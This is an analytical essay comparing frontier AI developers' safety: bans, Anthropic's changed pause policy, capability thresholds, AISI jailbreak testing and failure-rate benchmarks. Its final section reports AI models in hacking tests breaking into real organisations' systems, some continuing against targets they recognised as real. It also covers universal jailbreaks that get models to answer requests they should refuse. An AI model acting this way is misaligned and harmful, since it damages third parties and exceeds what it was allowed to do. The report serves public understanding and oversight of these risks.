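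Anthropic is half as risky as its rival in both cases, but its participation helps in one and does harm in the other. Opponents of the race are right that being safer than its rival doesn't prove that a company makes the world safer, but they would still need to know how the companies differ to work out which case applies.

### A moral line against building it

Premise 3 can also be defended without a forecast. On this view, it is wrong for anyone to build something that could well kill everyone, so it doesn't matter which developer is more careful.

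In 2025, Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, and Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued about this in the comments under Samin's post. Nanda defended the idea that a company could be right to build dangerous AI if doing so lowered the overall chance of extinction, though he did not defend everything Anthropic does. Pace held that joining the race was wrong even if the consequences seemed better.

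Pace asked Nanda to imagine an assassin who is about to kill two people but will spare one if you kill the other. If you do it, one person survives who would have died, and a court should still convict you of murder. Pace thought that people who follow fixed rules get better results, because nobody can calculate all the effects of breaking one. His example was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed after it misused customers' money. Pace guessed that Bankman-Fried would look back and regret certain deals and strategic moves, when the simpler lesson was not to take the customers' deposits.

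Nanda thought the comparison with murder failed because a person you don't kill lives, but if one company stops building AI, another may build it and everyone may die anyway. He added that ordinary morality has exceptions, such as letting a surgeon perform a dangerous operation on a dying patient, or letting a country keep nuclear weapons while its enemies have them. Pace answered that the surgeon needs the patient's consent. He also warned that a general who considers war inevitable will never take responsibility for starting one.

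Nanda and Pace also disagreed about degree and kind. Nanda pointed out that LessWrong had drawn attention to the dangers of AI and so had plausibly sped up its development. The difference between what Pace did and what Anthropic did seemed to him "more like a difference in scale than a difference in kind". Pace replied that a rule against building doomsday machines is simple and natural, like the rule against murder, whereas a rule against running a discussion site with high standards is not. Pace's categories, like the drink-driving limit, depend on their purpose, which here is to give people a rule they can follow under pressure.

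But a developer's conduct could change Pace's verdict. He allowed that a company might be only "morally murky" if it loudly told the public that it was building a potential doomsday machine and lobbied for the government to shut down its whole industry. He thought no existing developer came close to this. Nanda took the exception to mean that the two of them agreed in principle and disagreed only about how much a developer would have to do. Another commenter said that such a warning is closer to asking society for consent than to having a good forecast.

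A moral line also does not settle how much blame each person who crosses it deserves. A court can convict two burglars and give a longer sentence to the one who threatened the owner with a knife. Similarly, "no company may build this" does not imply that every company building it is equally reckless. Anyone who wants to judge the developers alike on moral grounds needs a separate argument for that.

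### A law that bans a category

In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a fixed legal limit on AI in the United States. Their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* says that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. It defines the term by what a system can do, covering any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that penalties would reach up to 20 years in prison in some cases and that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

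Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as "a line in the sand on one type of AI". The ban would apply to that type of system regardless of who builds it, so a developer with an excellent safety record would be treated the same as one with none. A practical advantage is that a court would not need to decide how careful the company had been.

The court would instead have to decide how capable the system was, which is also a matter of degree. The summary doesn't specify how broad a "broad range" of tasks must be. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits that the bill would ban. Drawing a line can still make sense, as it does with speed limits, even when cases just on either side of it differ little. But a developer facing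 prison needs to know which side of the line it is on.

Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, objects to a ban that is both permanent and unilateral, but would accept a temporary pause, even one lasting some years. The sponsors can partly answer the objection that the ban is unilateral, because the Act would direct the United States to seek international agreements, according to Sanders's office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that a ban in one country is not enough, so they campaign for a treaty. The ban's permanence is harder to defend. The 2025 statement that Sanders quoted in March would let a ban end once scientists and the public were satisfied, whereas a permanent ban would stay in force even if someone solved the problem, unless Congress repealed it.

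The Act leaves plenty of room for differences of degree below its line. It would pause the development of other advanced AI only until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Developers would then need approval before deploying these systems, and a company with better evidence of safety could presumably get it more easily.

People can also support the ban without believing that all developers are equally dangerous. Governments forbid even careful chemists to make nerve gas at home, although careless chemists would be more dangerous. Cappelletti quotes two supporters of the Act who seem to disagree about how likely disaster is. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential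 catastrophe".

### Choosing among developers that all fall short

If judges give every developer the same verdict whatever it does, becoming safer does nothing for a developer's reputation. Ratings that credit partial improvements give developers a reason to make them, provided that developers respond to ratings at all.

Supporters of a single verdict can reply that developers may get too much credit for partial progress. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of causing extinction and the standard is 1 in 1,000. If it halves its risk, it may receive a lot of praise and then relax, although its risk is still 50 times the standard. This is a good reason to report how much risk remains, but not to hide the reduction, since the next developer would then have less reason to start reducing its own risk.

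As with Alder and Birch, a single verdict also gives little help to employees, customers and inspectors who have to deal with the developers that exist. An engineer can refuse every developer by working in another industry, and a shop can do so by answering its own emails, but inspectors have no such choice. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe how cutting corners can be profitable. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years. Boeing played down flaws in the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. Both companies remain giants. If the most reckless developer does not lose business for its recklessness, inspectors have more reason to find out which one it is.

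Even plans to stop the race depend on differences between developers. *A frontier AI company should shut down* argues that one leading developer, no matter which, should close and announce that its technology is too dangerous. The announcement would signal to governments that the danger is serious, and to rival companies that coordination might be possible. The post also responds to the worry that closing the most safety-conscious company would end its safety research. It holds that this research is of little use against an AI takeover, and suggests that the company could instead spend all its remaining money on safety and coordination.

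But a reader pointed out that hardly anyone would take the announcement seriously from a company other than OpenAI or Anthropic, because it would look like an elaborate excuse for a failing business. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, doubts that the plan would work even there. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that many rivals do not believe in the risks and would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting. Karnofsky has an obvious interest in this conclusion. Still, he and the reader are both making claims about how particular companies differ, and anyone judging whether a shutdown would help has to examine those claims.

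The most troubling objection to ranking the developers is that praising the least bad one may legitimise the race. Samin writes that dozens of people help make Anthropic's models more capable although they would refuse to do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If he is right, Anthropic's reputation for safety is drawing people into the race who would otherwise have stayed out. A true statement about a difference of degree can do harm when people take it as permission, much as "light" cigarettes reassured smokers who might otherwise have quit.

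A judge who fears this effect can still report the difference, but should put the verdict in the same sentence: "This company is less reckless than its rivals, and it should stop too." An engineer with a job offer from Anthropic would then learn both the difference and the verdict, and the company would find it hard to use the sentence for recruiting.

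## The argument that one developer is different in kind

An engineer with a job offer from Anthropic will also hear the company argue that working there is more than the least bad choice. Its chief executive makes that case in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). He argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on how people build it, so one careful company can lower the risk from the whole industry. He says rivals can adopt the safety methods it publishes, they have to match its good practices to attract staff, and its reports on risk help the public oversee all developers. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and writes that if Anthropic works this way, the overall risk can be lower than if the company did not exist.

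Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose, and they chose a legal structure to protect that purpose from investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. In 2023 it set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no Anthropic shares, to choose some of its directors. The protection matters more now that anyone can buy shares. *AISN #86*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Anthropic's stock market launch in November 2026 raised more than $81 billion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

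Anthropic's corporate structure does not make it different in kind. OpenAI has also been a public benefit corporation since 2025, and xAI, which got an F from FLI's panel, was one until 2024. Anthropic's trust is more unusual, but its power over safety policy is limited. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's safety framework, the board consults the trust before approving changes to the policy, but the trust cannot veto them. Outsiders can tell from the structure who might stop a dangerous decision, but they cannot tell whether those people would do so.

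### What could make it a difference of kind

People who call Anthropic "the safe one" may have any of three claims in mind:

- Anthropic scores higher than its rivals.
- Anthropic would act differently from its rivals when safety is costly.
- Anthropic's existence makes its rivals safer.

A higher score is only a difference of degree. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points in FLI's index, but even if that lead is more than noise, the scores suggest a different dividing line. Google DeepMind, in third place, is 0.65 points behind Anthropic and 0.69 ahead of Meta. Splitting the nine companies at the widest gap would therefore put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on the same side.

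The claims about costly choices and about rivals are more promising, because they could justify different treatment. A mountain guide with better ropes than a competitor differs in degree, but one who turns back just below the summit in bad weather, even though the clients have paid to reach it, may differ in kind. People can trust that guide with a decision they would otherwise want to make themselves. Similarly, a regulator could rely more on the word of a developer that reliably stopped when it could not make a model safe. If a developer made its rivals safer, people who want less risk overall would have a reason to keep it in business even if they wanted to close the others.

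### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind. Keeping that promise could have been very expensive, so the promise was a good reason to think Anthropic would act differently from other developers when safety was costly.

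Anthropic dropped it in version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises unconditionally to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, which include filters that block dangerous requests. But security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry.

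An appendix lists the situations in which Anthropic would still delay. Most of them involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
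| Every competitor with a highly capable model has strong safeguards | To match them, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from what the appendix leaves out, and it covers the situation in which Anthropic would lose the most by delaying. The company may still choose to delay then, but it has made no promise that others could hold it to.

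Anthropic's main reason is that a careful developer that stops alone may make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also found that its tests could not show when a model had crossed a risk threshold. Anthropic (2026) gives the example of biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. More powerful models are released before longer laboratory studies are finished. A company that paused on such evidence would have a weak case for asking others to do the same.

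Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old version also gave Anthropic a motive to underrate its models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company to pause, which would have hurt the company badly and, he thought, done the public little good. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result, but he says he felt the pressure.

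This is a serious argument for changing the policy, but it weakens the case that Anthropic is different in kind. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, writes that he does not believe "any frontier AI company" will pause or significantly slow down alone because of such a policy, and he makes no exception for Anthropic.

The old promise was also weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. The first version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", but Anthropic broadened the exception in the second. By their account, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals did not keep up, whereas under version 3 it starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if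 rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund first disliked the new policy and then warmed to it, partly because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred honesty to a commitment the company would not keep. They also welcomed new regular reports in which Anthropic must assess the overall risk from its models, although the company still largely evaluates itself.

Some people had relied on the promise. One critic, commenting on Karnofsky's post, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and argues that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression that the promise was binding. He tells another commenter that complaints about a broken promise probably contain some truth, but that he has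 seen few specifics about who promised what. Even on his account, outsiders mistook a flexible plan for a fixed rule, and so mistook a difference of degree for a difference of kind.

Anthropic's rivals weakened their commitments too. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reports that OpenAI's framework leaves room to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently, that Google DeepMind has in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta has also backslid. Anthropic's framework still got the highest grade, a B-, because reviewers found it the most detailed, but none of the four companies now promises to stop regardless of what the others do. In July, FLI urged Anthropic to reverse the change. Anthropic's policy page (2026) lists four minor revisions since version 3.0, the latest of which, version 3.4, took effect that month.

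### A delay without a promise

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safety and security. Reporters disagree about what it delayed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, writes that the company delayed the model's training, while Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delay to its release. Delaying release mainly protects the public from misuse, but delaying training also postpones the dangers of a more capable model inside the company.

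Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and it was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. The delay and the staff moves are real sacrifices, and no rule forced the company to make them. This should surprise anyone who took Karnofsky's remark to mean that Anthropic would never slow down alone.

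But it is hard to tell how costly the delay will be. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not expect the delay to be disastrous for the business. A delay that let a rival take Anthropic's customers would be a harder test.

Amodei's proposals also give a rough idea of how far Anthropic will go alone. He wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days on its own, about a sixth to a quarter of the wait he wants for everyone. That is the kind of gap one would expect from a company somewhat more willing than its rivals to make sacrifices for safety.

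Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants much stricter safety measures, partly agrees. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, and sometimes does not. He adds that in other cases circumstances force its decisions in ways outsiders cannot easily see. If he is right, a regulator would still have to check each decision.

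### The record on military work

Anthropic made a clearer sacrifice in its dispute with the Pentagon. Early in 2026, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have accepted. By contrast, xAI has committed to military work "without ideological constraints".

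FLI's panel nevertheless criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including its reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed around 120 children. When journalists asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision.

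Anthropic can therefore refuse a customer on principle and still supply technology for uses that many people find abhorrent. Its two limits create a difference of kind for someone who worries mainly about domestic surveillance, because a company that rules out a use should be treated differently from one that will sell for any purpose. The limits matter little to someone who objects to any role for AI in choosing targets, as long as Anthropic allows that role when a human makes the final decision.

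The panel's criticism does not show that Anthropic's military record is worse than its rivals'. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also once banned military uses and reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026, but reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case. Closer scrutiny of the company with the best reputation is understandable, but it makes the comparison unreliable.

### Whether Anthropic makes its rivals safer

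A company could behave much like its rivals under pressure and still be worth having if it raised standards across the industry. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so since 2023, and note that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

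Anthropic was first, but that does not show how much of this it caused. Karnofsky developed the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and they proposed it for AI developers in general. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, governments got leading companies to pledge to write such frameworks. Some companies would probably have written them without Anthropic's example, though perhaps later or in less detail.

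Amodei also writes that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may mention the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give rivals a false impression of how much it matters to recruits. The approach is also limited to practices that candidates can see from outside.

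If rivals copy Anthropic when it strengthens its safety commitments, they may also copy it when it weakens them. One of FLI's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat on pausing had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But OpenAI added its clause about competitors in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's version 3, though six months after Anthropic had broadened its own footnote. People who credit Anthropic with the spread of frameworks because it came first should apply the same reasoning to the spread of exceptions, or be equally cautious about both.

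The reduction in rivals' risk must also outweigh the risk that Anthropic adds. Suppose a fourth developer, with a risk of only 5%, joins the three from the earlier example, whose independent risks of 10% each give a combined risk of 27.1%. If the others' risks stay the same, the combined risk rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 30.7%. To bring it back below 27.1%, the newcomer's example must cut each rival's risk from 10% to below about 8.4%. That seems possible, but it would be a large effect for an example to have.

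One objection is that a leading company also speeds up the field. Amodei admits this, though he says a leader has more power to raise other companies' standards. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he considers even Anthropic's own standard "woefully inadequate". He adds that a company can set a good example from second place, which Amodei concedes. So even someone who accepts that good practices spread may doubt that Anthropic needs to lead.

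### How rated organisations react

A leader's example has more influence if outsiders publish comparisons, because a company that lags then risks embarrassment. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a Stanford-led team first published in October 2023, offers some evidence. It lists 100 things a developer can disclose about how it builds its models, what the models can do and how people use them, and gives a point for each one disclosed.

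| Edition | Developers | Average score out of 100 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | First edition |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Same indicators, but developers sent in their own reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | About 40 | New indicators, and some companies scored for the first time |

The rise in 2024 was partly real, because developers responded to the index by disclosing information they had not made public before, on about 17 indicators each, on average. The new procedure also raised scores, since researchers no longer had to find everything themselves. The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the team added indicators on matters such as how companies acquire data and monitor the use of their models, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Harder questions or more secretive companies can lower the average even if no company discloses less,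 so the drop of 18 points does not measure how much transparency declined.

The index therefore supports a modest version of Amodei's argument, that public comparison can get companies to disclose more, at least for a while. FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, described a similar effect from FLI's own survey. He told Axios that it was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and that more than half of them now take part although there was little interest at first. But Tegmark has an interest in saying so, and xAI did not answer this time after taking part in earlier editions.

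Ratings can also lead institutions to change the wrong things. "Rankings and Reactivity" (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, describes how American law schools responded to the rankings in *U.S. News & World Report*. Schools moved money into scholarships for applicants with high test scores and into brochures meant to impress the people who rated them. Some put weaker applicants into part-time programmes, whose students the magazine did not count, or gave temporary jobs to their own graduates to improve their employment figures. Deans who disliked the rankings felt they had to respond anyway, because applicants and employers used them.

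AI developers face similar temptations. A company can publish a safety framework to satisfy a scorecard without giving anyone the authority to enforce it, which was the panel's complaint about xAI. If rivals respond to Anthropic's lead by copying its documents but not its spending on safety, their scores may rise faster than their safety improves.

### Fifteen per cent instead of ten

Some critics reject the claim that Anthropic is the safe developer. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public statement that the Center for AI Safety led in November 2026, says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of using its safety branding to win over investors, employees and the public while racing to build AI that improves itself. Tegmark signed it, although the institute he chairs had ranked Anthropic first four months earlier. The two judgments are compatible, but readers who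 see only the statement may wrongly conclude that Anthropic's rivals are safer.

A commenter on LessWrong expresses the same disappointment in terms of degree, guessing that most AI companies care about safety maybe 10% as much as they should, and that Anthropic cares 15% as much as it should. On these figures, which are impressions rather than measurements, the difference can look large or small. Anthropic would care 50% more than most other companies, but would close only 5 of the 90 percentage points between them and where they should be.

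The commenter also guesses that Anthropic does less harm per dollar than an average company, but sees a significant chance, below 50%, that it will be the worst of all, because its greater but still insufficient care might create a false sense of security that prevents good regulation. This view is coherent, since a modest improvement can falsely reassure legislators, just as "light" cigarettes reassured smokers.

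Anthropic's defenders can reply that partial improvements are worth having. Karnofsky says he wants as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain", and he rejects the idea that disaster is almost certain unless companies adopt dramatically better measures. If he is right, the extra five points matter even though 85 are missing, but they may hardly matter if he is wrong about the likelihood of disaster.

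The worry about false security has a different answer, which is that Anthropic's leaders ask for regulation themselves. Amodei's November essay calls for mandatory risk assessments, external evaluators inside the companies and a legal limit on how fast AI may be used to improve AI. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and Mowshowitz strongly agrees on that point. But the signatories of the November statement call Anthropic's lobbying self-serving, and in March Williams and Freund thought the company was doing too little to push for regulation, given its own argument that no company can solve the problem alone.

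Karnofsky grants, in an answer far down his long post, that "We can't leave this up to the companies." One reader wished he had said so more prominently. Both Karnofsky and Amodei reject the conclusion that the industry can regulate itself, which a legislator might draw from seeing Anthropic at the top of a ranking.

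## Judging models: thresholds, failure rates and incidents

Legislators who do not want to leave safety to the companies need a way to judge the models themselves. Evaluators can measure what a model can do, how often its safeguards fail and what happens when it acts on its own. This evidence comes in degrees, but someone has to decide whether to release the model.

### How a capability threshold works

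Developers act on differences of degree by setting capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with making known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 still had several weaknesses that had kept Claude Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and Anthropic thinks these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 could replace scarce human experts.

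Anthropic has placed at least four models below the CB-2 threshold since June 2026, but not with the same confidence. In June, Anthropic (2026) placed Mythos 5 below the threshold and called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 gave the same verdict "with some uncertainty". Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later and differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, and in November Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 as well. Readers who see only the verdicts cannot tell that Anthropic was already finding the question hard in June.

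A developer still needs a threshold, because it has to either switch the safeguards on or leave them off. Suppose, using invented figures, that strong safeguards work perfectly but cost a model's users $10 million because the filters also block honest biologists. Leaving them off would cause $1 billion of damage if the model has the dangerous ability, and none otherwise. The safeguards are worth their cost if the probability that the model has the ability, multiplied by $1 billion, is more than $10 million, so the threshold is a probability of 1%.

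| Probability that the model has the ability | Expected damage without safeguards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $5 million | Leave them off |
| 2% | $20 million | Switch them on |
| 60% | $600 million | Switch them on |

The model with a 2% chance of having the ability gets the same safeguards as the one with a 60% chance, which is thirty times as likely to have it. The model with a 0.5% chance gets different safeguards from the 2% model, although both probably lack the ability. All three decisions are sensible, but anyone who later reads "safeguards on" as a measurement will misjudge how likely the models are to have the ability.

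In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on its own. OpenAI treated the agent as having "High" capability in biology, a threshold in its safety framework, and activated the matching safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The label was a precaution, so anyone who read it as a finding would have overestimated what OpenAI knew.

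A release decision can also have more than two possible outcomes. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A company that tracks how close a model is to a threshold can also respond before the model crosses it. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, even though it judged all three models to be below CB-2.

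Outsiders can supply evidence without deciding whether a model crosses a threshold. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 over ten business days to see whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, but said it was not trying to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic made that judgment itself and found no sustained doubling of its pace of development that it could attribute to AI. It described the outside results as consistent with its conclusion, which is a weaker claim than that METR confirmed it.

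### When a threshold marks a difference of kind

A capability threshold marks a difference of kind if crossing it makes a new type of harm possible or calls for a response that wasn't needed below it. Otherwise, models on either side of the threshold differ only in degree.

The thresholds in OpenAI's April 2025 framework pass both parts of this test. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one with Critical capability could open up unprecedented ones. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability also requires them during development, when only the company's own staff can use the model.

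Anthropic's CB-2 threshold also marks a difference in kind, since existing vaccines, treatments and detectors may not work against a new weapon. The ability that leads to such a weapon can still grow gradually, which is a reason to measure it well before a model reaches the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2 but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. If he is right, a series of results just below the threshold gives less warning than it seems to.

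A doubling in the pace of AI research is harder to defend as a difference of kind. Nothing becomes possible at 2.1 times the old pace that was impossible at 1.9 times. The threshold can still pass the second part of the test only if the company or a regulator does something at that point that it would not have done earlier.

### Safeguards that always fail in the end

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' safeguards by attacking them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI reported finding a "universal jailbreak" in every system it had tested, meaning an attack that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. This is good evidence that every model's safeguards can be broken. People sometimes conclude from this that it makes no difference which model one uses.

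The conclusion leaves out a large difference between models. AISI tested two leading models released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find such an attack for questions about biological misuse on one model and more than 7 hours on the other, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice to take far longer.

Makers of safes have long faced this problem. In the United States, a TL-15 or TL-30 rating means that professionals with tools failed to get into the safe within 15 or 30 minutes of work. People in the trade know that the professionals would get in eventually, but jewellers still pay more for a TL-30 safe because the extra 15 minutes gives the police time to arrive.

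But unlike a burglary, a jailbreak can be shared, so seven hours of one expert's work could serve thousands of people with no skill. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can repair the weakness, and AISI tells companies what it finds so that they can. Once a developer has published a model's weights, however, it cannot repair the copies that other people run. AISI adds that users can cheaply remove a published model's trained refusals. For someone planning a response to jailbreaks, the difference between hosted and open-weight models is therefore one of kind.

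The 40-fold figure can also mislead in the other direction, because it comes from only two models and concerns biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas. The UK government's announcement of the report could be read as describing progress across the industry, since it said the time needed had risen from minutes to several hours "between model generations". But AISI found that basic attacks still worked on some other recent systems, and that protection was often weaker outside biology. Customers also can't assume that a more capable model is better protected. In data from a public attack competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted.

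The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reports that AISI's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The earlier test took seven hours, but it concerned biology, so the shorter time does not show that safeguards got worse. In September, Anthropic reported that it had not found a critical-severity jailbreak for Opus 5.5. This is encouraging, but the result depends on how hard people looked.

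### Grading by failure rate

Measuring how often models fail shows differences between them that asking only whether they can fail would hide. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops tests for AI systems, measures failure rates with its AILuminate benchmark. The benchmark gives a chatbot thousands of prompts that invite harmful answers in 12 categories, from defamation to weapons capable of mass killing, and calculates what share of the answers break the benchmark's rules.

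The chatbot's grade depends mainly on how that share compares with a reference system's. MLCommons builds the reference from the two open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (small by current standards) that do best on the test. The right-hand column of this table shows what the range for each grade would be if the reference system broke the rules in 2% of its answers, a made-up figure.

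| Grade | Rule-breaking answers | With a reference rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Above 6% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times, up to 3 times | Above 3%, up to 6% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times | 1% to 3% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times | Below 1% |
| Excellent | Below 0.1%, whatever the reference rate | Below 0.1% |

A chatbot that gives 84 rule-breaking answers to 12,000 prompts has a rate of 0.7%, which is 0.35 times the reference rate, so it is rated Very Good. To be rated Excellent, it would have to give fewer than 12 such answers. A second chatbot that improves from 7% to 4% moves from Poor to Fair, whereas under a simple pass mark of 0.1% it would fail both times and its improvement would not show.

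AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reports several limits that MLCommons acknowledges. The first version tested only single questions and answers in English, and a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next. The grades are also relative to a reference rate. If that rate fell to 0.4%, the chatbot with a rate of 0.7% would drop from Very Good to Fair without having changed.

A failure rate also leaves out how bad the failures are. The chatbot with 84 rule-breaking answers might have produced only defamatory remarks, while a rival produced 22 defamatory remarks and two sets of working instructions for making nerve gas. The rival's failure rate would be less than a third as high, yet few people would prefer to release it. If a defamatory remark counts as 1 and a set of instructions as some larger number *w*, the first chatbot scores 84 and the rival 22 + 2*w*, so the rival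 is worse whenever *w* is more than 31. Nobody can say exactly what *w* is, but ranking the two chatbots only requires knowing that it is above 31.

MLCommons also grades each category of hazard, which helps, but two failures in 1,000 prompts about weapons would be a rate of only 0.2%. If the reference rate in that category were 2%, the rival would still earn a Very Good there, so someone has to read the answers. AISI similarly notes that in its own tests, a model that complies with a forbidden request may still give information that is wrong or that a novice cannot use.

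An overall rate can also stay the same while the mix of failures changes. In tests with several exchanges, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 did better than its predecessor, Opus 5, in conversations about biological weapons but worse in conversations about tracking people and influencing the public. A biosecurity official and a journalist in hiding could reasonably disagree about which model is safer.

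### Test models in real companies' systems

An agent can do harm through its actions without writing a harmful answer. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into real organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. All three developers had used exercises from the testing firm Irregular in which a model has to break into a fictional target, but a configuration error had left the test computers connected to the internet.

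| Developer | Number | Conduct | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four incidents, in seven test runs | Varied from stopping to continuing against a target the model had recognised as real | Anthropic searched its records and published what it found, in July and September |
| Google | Three companies | Stopped each time, according to Google | Google confirmed a newspaper report in September |
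| Meta | One company | Exploited a security flaw | Meta confirmed a news report in August |

Anthropic began searching its test runs for incidents after OpenAI disclosed one of its own. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search, which covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents. In September, Anthropic added a fourth, from January, which the first search had missed.

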